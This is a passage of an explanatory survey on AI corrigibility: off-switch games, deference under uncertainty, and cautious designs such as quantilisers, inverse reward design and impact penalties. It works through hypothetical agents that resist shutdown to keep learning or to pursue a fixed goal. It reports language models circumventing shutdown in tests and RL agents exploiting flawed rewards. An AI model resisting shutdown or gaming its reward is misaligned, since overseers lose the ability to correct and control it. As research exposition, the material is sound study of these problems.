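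People can make such deals about values too. Ava and Ben each have 50 units, and both give 10% credence to a moral theory on which resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values resources equally whichever theory is right. Ben promises Ava all his resources if the theory proves correct, and she promises him 6 of her units if it doesn't. Ben's expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4 and Ava's from 545 to about 1,040. They would need a way to settle whether the theory is correct, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both trust.

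Ava's gain is limited, however much resources matter under the theory. She can get at most all of Ben's units, so trading with him can at most double what she has if the theory is right. Trading with many people at fair odds could multiply her units in that case by at most about ten, because the theory has a one in ten chance of being correct.

Deals like these may also be hard to enforce. A country that became sure of winning would have a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority could stop it. The two sides might keep their power balanced as they grew, or build AI systems to enforce the terms, but Forethought is unsure whether either would work. Courts can enforce private contracts, but in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

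The more serious worry is that people would commit their resources before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought discusses tests of understanding, ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, and a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, such as 10%. With such a cap, someone who later changed her mind about what matters would still have most of her resources to use as she now thought best.

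## 2016 to 2026: deferring to people, and what happens when nothing is left to learn

An agent that doubts its goals can also leave the decision to somebody who knows them better. AI researchers call this deference and have mainly studied the case where a person may switch a machine off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent that because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that a machine unsure of its goal can have a reason to leave the switch working.

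### A robot with an off switch

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only she knows how much a proposed action is worth to her. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

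Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without the person the robot would do best to switch itself off. If it defers to her and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action is good or bad. They compare this result to Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

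The robot must also treat her decision as evidence about its goal. If it believed the off switch was pressed at random, waiting would amount to a random choice between acting and being off, which can't beat choosing the better of the two.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, she blocks a tenth of the good actions and allows a tenth of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6. Deferring remains the best option until her error rate reaches about 43%, after which the robot should switch itself off.

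The robot's own credence matters as much as her error rate.

| Credence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Once the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot should defer only while its credence that the action is good is between about 18% and 95%. At a credence of 99%, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 to the expected payoff, so the robot would act without her if asking reduced the payoff by more than that.

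Real mistakes are less uniform. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents an irrational person by a random utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that its irrational people minimise their own utility, which is unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their person allows an action of utility *U* with probability

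$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 5, she blocks the +10 action about 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only about 2% of the time, and deferring is worth 5.1.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best other option is

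$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here *π*′(*U*) is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its utility, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions depend closely on the action's utility. The second is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

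Designers might respond by making the robot less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot then defers more but is less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Learning the goal instead of obeying

In the game, the robot can learn about its goal only from what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell.

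Suppose people want to switch off the agent with the wire and finish the job themselves. They know which product the customer wants, but they waste 30% of the wire, so they would get 70. The agent would get 60 by guessing. If these were the only two options, it should let them switch it off.

But it can also stay on and watch them until it knows which product is right. If watching uses up 10 units of wire, it gets 90 by making the product itself. The agent therefore prefers learning from people to obeying them. It would accept the shutdown only if learning took more than 30 units.

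The agent may also resist before it has learned anything. Suppose people want to switch it off today, but it can't watch them until next week. If it expects watching them to bring it 90, it has a reason to stop them today, even though it has only a 60% credence in paperclips. It can resist while agreeing that they know more about the goal than it does, because it expects to learn what they know.

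This has done no harm so far, since the customer gets 90 units of what he wants instead of 70. The danger is that the right goal may not be among the agent's candidates. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. People try to switch it off. They argue that they would fill the universe with things they value, many of them in the right colour, whereas the AI might pick the wrong one. The AI asks for their favourite colour, is told "red", and makes red paperclips.

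### Doubt that no evidence can remove

The agent may never become certain. In the exchange with Stuart Russell, Yudkowsky says that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its doubt, or when that evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it. Suppose the agent with the wire has learned all it can and still gives staples a credence of 0.1. It then maximises the fixed mixture 0.9*p* + 0.1*s*, as it would if that mixture had been its goal from the start. It makes only paperclips and has the same reason to resist shutdown as any agent with a fixed goal.

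So doubt alone does not make an agent cautious. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, suggests that caution depends on how much the agent expects to learn. The post measures this by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{later}}\,\|\,P_{\text{now}})\big],$$

the average distance between the agent's later credences and its present ones. (*D*ₖₗ is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.) An agent whose goal depends on a fair coin in a sealed and destroyed box has a full bit of doubt but expects to learn nothing, so it acts at once. The agent with the order book has slightly less doubt, 0.97 bits, but expects to learn about 0.27 bits by reading the book, and may therefore wait.

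Even this measure is only approximate, because an answer that would not change the agent's plan, such as the customer's preferred box colour, gives the agent no reason to wait. The expected gain also shrinks as the agent learns. michaelcohen cites a theorem that the gain goes to zero in the long run, and believes this happens fast. By then, the agent needs a good grasp of its true goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies in the comments that this grasp need not be perfect. A household robot does no great harm if it never finds the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

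Designers can't preserve deference by convincing the agent that it can't learn the goal from watching people. The agent has a reason to hand over its wire only if it expects people to use the wire well. If it expects them to make whichever product is right, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it expects them to make the same thing in either case, such as the dual-purpose clip from the last section, it learns nothing about the goal by watching them, but it can make the clip itself. If people waste 30% of the wire and the clip is 90% as good as the right product, they get 63, while the agent, which wastes none, gets 90. If the agent believes that people's actions are unrelated to the right goal, it has no reason to defer to them.

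### Whether the prior is to blame

One defence of the off-switch approach is that an agent that has the right goal on its list and interprets evidence soundly resists shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. The agent with the wire does get more for the customer than people would. If its resistance does harm, the fault must lie in its prior (its initial credences) or in how it interprets evidence.

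Stuart Russell gives Yudkowsky a similar reply, saying that an AI could become certain that people want coloured paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a prior probability of zero. He adds that a small error in the prior need not be disastrous. If the AI ends up with a goal that achieves 99.9% of what people want, they will probably still be far better off than without the AI.

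He also questions whether "stay on and keep observing" is an exception to the original theorem. Staying on is itself an action, and it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. The AI should announce this plan too and let people stop it, unless it is certain that staying on is harmless or already knows what they will decide. In the wire example, however, people can only switch the agent off now or lose control of it. The agent has already worked out what each choice would lead to, so by its own calculation it gains nothing from their decision.

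Designers want an off switch because they don't trust themselves to write a correct prior, so blaming the prior when the switch fails doesn't solve their problem. If the switch works only when the prior is right, designers who make an agent uncertain about its goal still have the hard task of finding a learning procedure that would reach the right goal given unlimited evidence. People make mistakes and sometimes want things they would reject on reflection. The procedure must therefore separate what people value from what they do, and more data on what they do doesn't by itself show how to separate the two.

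Stuart Russell considers it progress to replace a list of human values with a rule for finding them. He compares it to writing a method for calculating square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values, but he thinks any rule people can now state would lead to a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, but they still couldn't switch it off or edit the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

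An AI's doubt about its goals might still help for a while, if the AI still has much to learn from the evidence and research into human decision making keeps pace with the AI. But designers with a prior that could reliably learn human preferences might not need to put it into a powerful agent. They could run the learning procedure and examine the result before building an agent that acts on it.

In his comments on michaelcohen's post, Shah says he doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. He doubts the approach for two other reasons. It seems hard to write a list of utility functions that is certain to include the right one, and hard to say how likely each observation would be if a given utility function were right. Designers choose these likelihoods and can't check them against any fact about the world. If they could solve both problems, he would accept an AI that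 prevented people from switching it off, because its goals would be the right ones.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) works through the first of these difficulties. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine shares a person's reward function but must learn what it is. If the machine's prior or its model of possible rewards is wrong, more evidence does not make its beliefs more accurate, and it can make people worse off when it departs from what they recommend. One remedy is for the machine to check whether its model fits and defer permanently if it does not, but this helps only if the part of the model that does the checking works.

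### Why a machine may not ask

The problem of fully updated deference arises for a machine that learns very well. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that machines might also refuse to defer because they can't be sure of learning the truth, or because they don't value learning.

His main example is an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, it books 90% of the time, at an average value of 45, so deferring is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2% in her answers would cancel the gain of 0.5. Errors might occur because Rob mishears her, or because she deceives it or herself about what she wants.

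The more confident a robot is that an action is good, the more reliable a person must be for deferring to them to be worthwhile. In the example with +10 and −20, a robot with a credence of 0.9 in the good outcome defers to anyone who errs less than 18% of the time. At 0.99 the limit falls to 2%, and at 0.999 to 0.2%. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is a degree of confidence at which the robot does better to act alone.

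This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring to someone differs from learning from her. If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem ensures only that Rob loses nothing by listening, not that he will do what she says.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably wrong if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying Alice's preferences correctly, and a correct prior over her preferences may be just as hard to specify. A more powerful machine with a strange prior might be too confident to ask before carrying out a plan against climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

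Neth's other reason for doubt is that the machine might prefer not to learn the answer. Designers might build machines that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such machines can refuse free evidence, as Russell's examples about the sticker and the coins showed. Machines that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can refuse it too.

A machine can also refuse evidence if it has any doubt that it will update correctly, as in the example of the order book read backwards. Neth thinks real machines will have such doubt. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it. A machine is also a physical system that can malfunction, and an advanced one would probably know this.

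Neth thinks misleading answers are common enough to matter, though he doesn't estimate how often machines would fail to defer. He also thinks a single failure could be catastrophic if the action were irreversible. He concludes that researchers can prove machines will defer if they make strong assumptions, but those assumptions may not describe real machines. Under weaker assumptions, which describe more machines, researchers can prove little.

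### What each side knows

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They find that the AI may then do better by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking uses no resources.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

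| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, she can avoid the −5 by refusing on version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

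Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person without loss if the person's observations contain everything relevant in the AI's, and that it never needs to defer if its own observations contain everything relevant in the person's. The second case is a formal counterpart of the fully updated agent, which has learned everything people can tell it.

Between these extremes, better information can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions, the person at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the AI does best by always asking. If she sees the full number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Adding one message to those the AI can send can have the same effect, and can even turn an AI that always asks into one that hardly ever does. Designers who trust the shared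 goal should welcome these changes, but those who want the off switch as protection against a wrong goal may prefer an AI that asks more often, even with a lower expected payoff.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot plans to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to its operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. The operator can't see this and puts the chance at 30%, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

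If the robot asked, the operator would tell it to go ahead. The robot knows this, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it brings the shelf down without asking. It is not sure what she values, but if she would stop it when asked, it would do better to ask even with only a 50% credence that she has these preferences. The robot doesn't ask because she doesn't treat the question as a warning. If both understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it. Tong shows that repeated rounds can help them reach this understanding, as the operator sees the results of earlier actions and learns what the robot's questions mean, although she responds to each question a round late.

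### Systems that may have no such doubt

All of these models apply to machines that represent their doubt about the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained systems usually have settled goals, in which case the off-switch result would not cover them. It also cites Paul Christiano's opposing view that a system that accepts some correction tends to become easier to correct, and notes that no result shows which view is correct.

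Experiments with language models provide only indirect evidence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

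Thorstad concludes that much of this resistance may come from unclear instructions, and that a test with harmless maths problems is weak evidence of how a machine would behave if its actions were catastrophic. He also argues that the usual theoretical reasons for expecting machines to resist shutdown depend on overly strong assumptions. A machine may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would prevent it from achieving most of them.

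### Deference as a separate goal

Designers can also give a machine a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues reach this idea from the off-switch game, proving that a machine that learns a person's utility function from her choices always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, the machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that function, and even this may not be enough.

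They add that some choices that look like mistakes are not. When trainers force someone to choose between two answers that she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes she can rank everything will judge her irrational and may defer to her less. They therefore want machines to recognise that a person may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equal.

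They propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should have lexical priority, meaning that it outranks any amount of success at the task. No finite bonus for obedience can guarantee this if the task's utility has no upper limit.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate goals. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Because he limits the task's utility, he can give the goals finite weights that are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

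In a simplified version with only the first and last goals, suppose the robot in the off-switch game is certain that its action is worth +10, and the person errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 10 and deferring 9, so the robot acts. If its designers add 21 for deferring and subtract 21 for acting without permission, deferring is worth 30 and acting −11. The robot now defers no matter how sure it is, and learning more about the task can't change this.

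Nayebi proves that when there is a single decision to make, his machine always waits for permission, even if it and the person know different things. He extends the guarantee to a series of decisions and to machines that build copies of themselves. If the machine has learned its five goals only approximately, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. But no general method can determine whether a machine will stay safe forever after an attacker has modified it arbitrarily.

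A machine that always defers makes decisions only as good as those of the people it defers to. In the original example, with a credence of 0.6, deferring to someone who decides at random is worth −1, which is worse than switching off. Nayebi shows that a machine can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To prove that his design benefits people on average, he has to assume that switching the machine off isn't harmful on average, and that the person switches it off whenever her evidence favours doing so.

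## 2016 to 2026: cautious designs that do not rely on the agent's own estimate

An agent that decides when to stop investigating relies on its own credences, so if these are wrong, it will stop at the wrong point. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in paperclips, but a faulty prior leaves the agent at 0.99. It then values the full answer at 1 unit of wire instead of 40. If offered the answer for 10 units, the agent refuses and makes paperclips, which yields 60 units on average, although accepting would have yielded 90. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent uses the same credences to judge the value of further thought.

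Nayebi's remedy is to give deferring a fixed priority, which requires people who can judge each action. Other designs limit what the agent may do while its goal is uncertain, and these limits are meant to work even if the agent's estimates are poor.

### Minimising the largest regret

One rule leaves credences out altogether. An action's regret under a candidate is the amount by which it falls short of the best action for that candidate. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

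$$\arg\min_a\,\max_i\,\Big[\max_b u(b,i)-u(a,i)\Big].$$

An agent that puts *p* units of wire into paperclips has a regret of 100 − *p* if paperclips are right and *p* if staples are. The larger of these numbers is smallest at *p* = 50, so the agent divides its wire equally. Its utility is then 50 whichever product is right, while putting all the wire into the more probable product has an expected utility of 60.

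This agent is more willing to investigate than one that maximises expected utility. If the full answer uses up *c* units, the agent's regret after spending them is *c* under both candidates, so it should spend up to 50 units instead of 40. It even benefits from asking a single factory worker who is right 60% of the time. Following his answer gets it 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 on average under either candidate, which is better than 50.

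But the rule depends heavily on the list of candidates. If somebody adds thumbtacks, the agent divides its wire three ways and secures only 33, even if thumbtacks have one chance in a million of being right. The rule also depends on scale. If the staple function is ten times larger, the agent puts 91 units into staples regardless of the evidence.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier worked on robust policies for machines with uncertain rewards in 2010, and Shun Zhang and colleagues applied minimax regret to questions about side effects in 2018. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that designers may be unable to write down a reasonable set of reward functions for a robust method to cover.

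### Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser needs no list of rival goals. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Its utility function leaves out something important, and the designers may not know what it is.

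A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions people have taken in the same job. It ranks them by its utility function and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* shrinks it gets closer to always taking the highest-ranked ordinary action.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to run the factory, and the one that makes the most paperclips also starts a fire. A maximiser always chooses it. Ordinary workers choose it one time in 1,000, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 chooses it one time in 100, because it picks from the best 100. In general, if *D*(*a*) is the probability of an action in ordinary behaviour, the quantiliser's probability *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that the utility function leaves out, and *c* is never negative, then

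$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. Taylor also proved that any other strategy has a guarantee no better than some quantiliser's when designers know only that the hidden harm is never negative and that its average under ordinary behaviour is below some limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. If these effects have no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because ordinary behaviour might be harmless on average only when a few great benefits offset some great harms, and a quantiliser might select the harms and miss the benefits. If the hidden harm has a fixed maximum but the hidden benefit has none, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

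Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using people's demonstrations and a flawed stand-in for the true score. Agents trained to maximise the stand-in exploited it. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers got better true scores than these agents on all three tasks. But pure imitation did somewhat better than quantilising on the car and pinball tasks, and the guarantee applied only to pinball. Quantilising clearly improved on imitation only for the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01.

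The guarantee also gives little protection against mistakes that ordinary people make often. Suppose workers are equally likely to put any share of the 100 units of wire into paperclips. With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks a plan that puts 90 to 100 units into paperclips. If it should have made staples, it wastes 95 units on average, compared with 50 for ordinary plans. The guarantee limits the average waste to ten times the ordinary amount, but that is 500 units, so it rules out nothing.

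Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If the agent quantilises separately each day with *q* = 0.1, a particular ten-day sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Harms that add up from day to day stay within the tenfold limit, but a harm that needs all ten steps may exceed it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A reply to a comment on Forethought's newsletter says that nobody has worked out how to train a quantiliser.

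### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A designer usually writes a goal with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and stay unsure about everything else.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through the first lava it meets. But a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior on her test maps, so the lack of one is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

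The robot infers the intended reward weights *w*\* from the weights *w̃* that Alice wrote, using the model

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi\,]\big).$$

Here *φ* lists features, such as the number of steps on grass, of the path that a robot following *w̃* takes on the test maps. The dot product *w*\*·*φ* scores that path by the intended weights. A larger *β* means a more skilful designer.

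Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the path whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. Being unsure about lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it, because a robot that maximised its expected reward would act on the average of the possible reward functions.

They tested this on grid maps that were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped when lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another, by going to a target that registered as a target on both. It did less well when Alice's reward function depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of the raw sensor readings, and the labels do not depend linearly on those readings.

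Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because adding a constant to one of the reward functions can change which is worst. In the wire example, if the agent scores each plan by its gain over making nothing, an even split has the best worst case. If it scores plans by their gain over making only paperclips, any staples count as a loss under the paperclip function, so it makes only paperclips. Likewise, it makes only staples if that is the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results from the robot's average behaviour on the test maps, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

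The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask the designer further questions about what it is still unsure of, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with such questions. The answers help only if the robot is considering the intended reward function or something close to it.

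### Keeping other goals within reach

Designers can often correct an agent's goal after they see a mistake, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken something it needs for the corrected goal. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, therefore penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at many tasks, probably including the one its designers intended.

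Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) measure how well the agent could still do at another goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximises its main reward *R* minus a penalty:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The other goals don't have to include the right one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method in five small grid worlds. The table compares the method with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach.

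| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

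These results come from a version that plans ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test unless λ was above 1. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal often goes with the ability to achieve others.

The choice of baseline explains some of the failures. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats every change as damage, and in the last test it blocks the pallet. An agent that instead compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted is penalised for as long as the rescued vase stays whole, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also penalise increases in ability, because an agent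 that escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

A large penalty weight λ stops the agent from doing its task. In the grid worlds, finishing the task ends the episode and with it every chance to pursue other goals, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. In the wire example, the main reward is the share of wire made into paperclips, and the other goals are making staples and thumbtacks. Each unit of wire used on paperclips lowers the agent's ability to make either of the others by one unit, so using a share *x* gives a reward of *x*(1 − λ). The agent makes only paperclips if λ is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1. The method works better when the agent can choose between a destructive and a careful way of doing the same job.

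*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels and many possible side effects. The agent had only one other goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the other goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust λ as the agent works. If the target is one violation in 20 actions, each violation raises λ by 19 times as much as each safe action lowers it. They prove that this keeps the long-run violation rate at or below the target, provided the overseers' scores and the baseline action meet certain conditions. In their tests on coding tasks and text games, violation rates came close to the targets. But λ rises only after a violation is observed, so the method offers little protection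 against a disaster that can happen only once.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure how the world works and which events bring reward. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until the set holds more than a chosen fraction β of its credence. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across these models and picks the plan for which that figure is highest.

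Such an agent would never explore on its own, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, weighted by its credences, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate for acting itself by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

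In the wire example, an agent with β = 0.95 considers both candidates, splits its wire and is sure of 50. The people from the last section, who know the right product but waste 30% of the wire, would get 70. The difference is 0.2 on Cohen and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With that margin, the agent hands control to the people one time in ten. But if a faulty prior gave paperclips a credence of 0.99, the same agent would ignore staples and make only paperclips. It would need a β of at least 0.99 to stay cautious.

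Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads brings twice the reward, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event *E* within a certain level of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

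$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where *w*_E is the agent's initial credence in a model that matches reality exactly until *E* happens and predicts zero reward from then on. As long as *E* has not happened, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one, so experience can't rule it out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps avoiding *E* long after it has stopped asking questions, even if its designers never thought of *E*.

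This protection requires extreme pessimism. If *w*_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to ignore no more than a hundred-millionth of its credence. The theorem covers unprecedented good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may also refuse to try a new cure unless its mentor tries it first. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is on the agent's list. They prove performance results only for the long run and don't show how many mistakes the agent will make before then. The full calculation is also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

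In that design, the agent decides when to call for help. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) studies shutdown games, in which a human overseer decides when to intervene. He proves that an obedient and cautious system does not harm a vigilant overseer. Obedience alone is not enough, because an obedient system might still influence whether anyone tells it to shut down, or leave copies of itself running after it has shut down.

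### How much a designer would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculated a lower bound on how detailed a description of the goal would have to be to remove the need for caution. They consider an agent that knows its environment, has a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, and pursues that goal as well as possible.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen at random usually achieves little, good or bad. A robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, just falls over. A highly capable agent that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing of value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between these two levels. If *r*\* is the true reward function and *r̂* is the one the agent pursues, a safe result requires

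$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\big).$$

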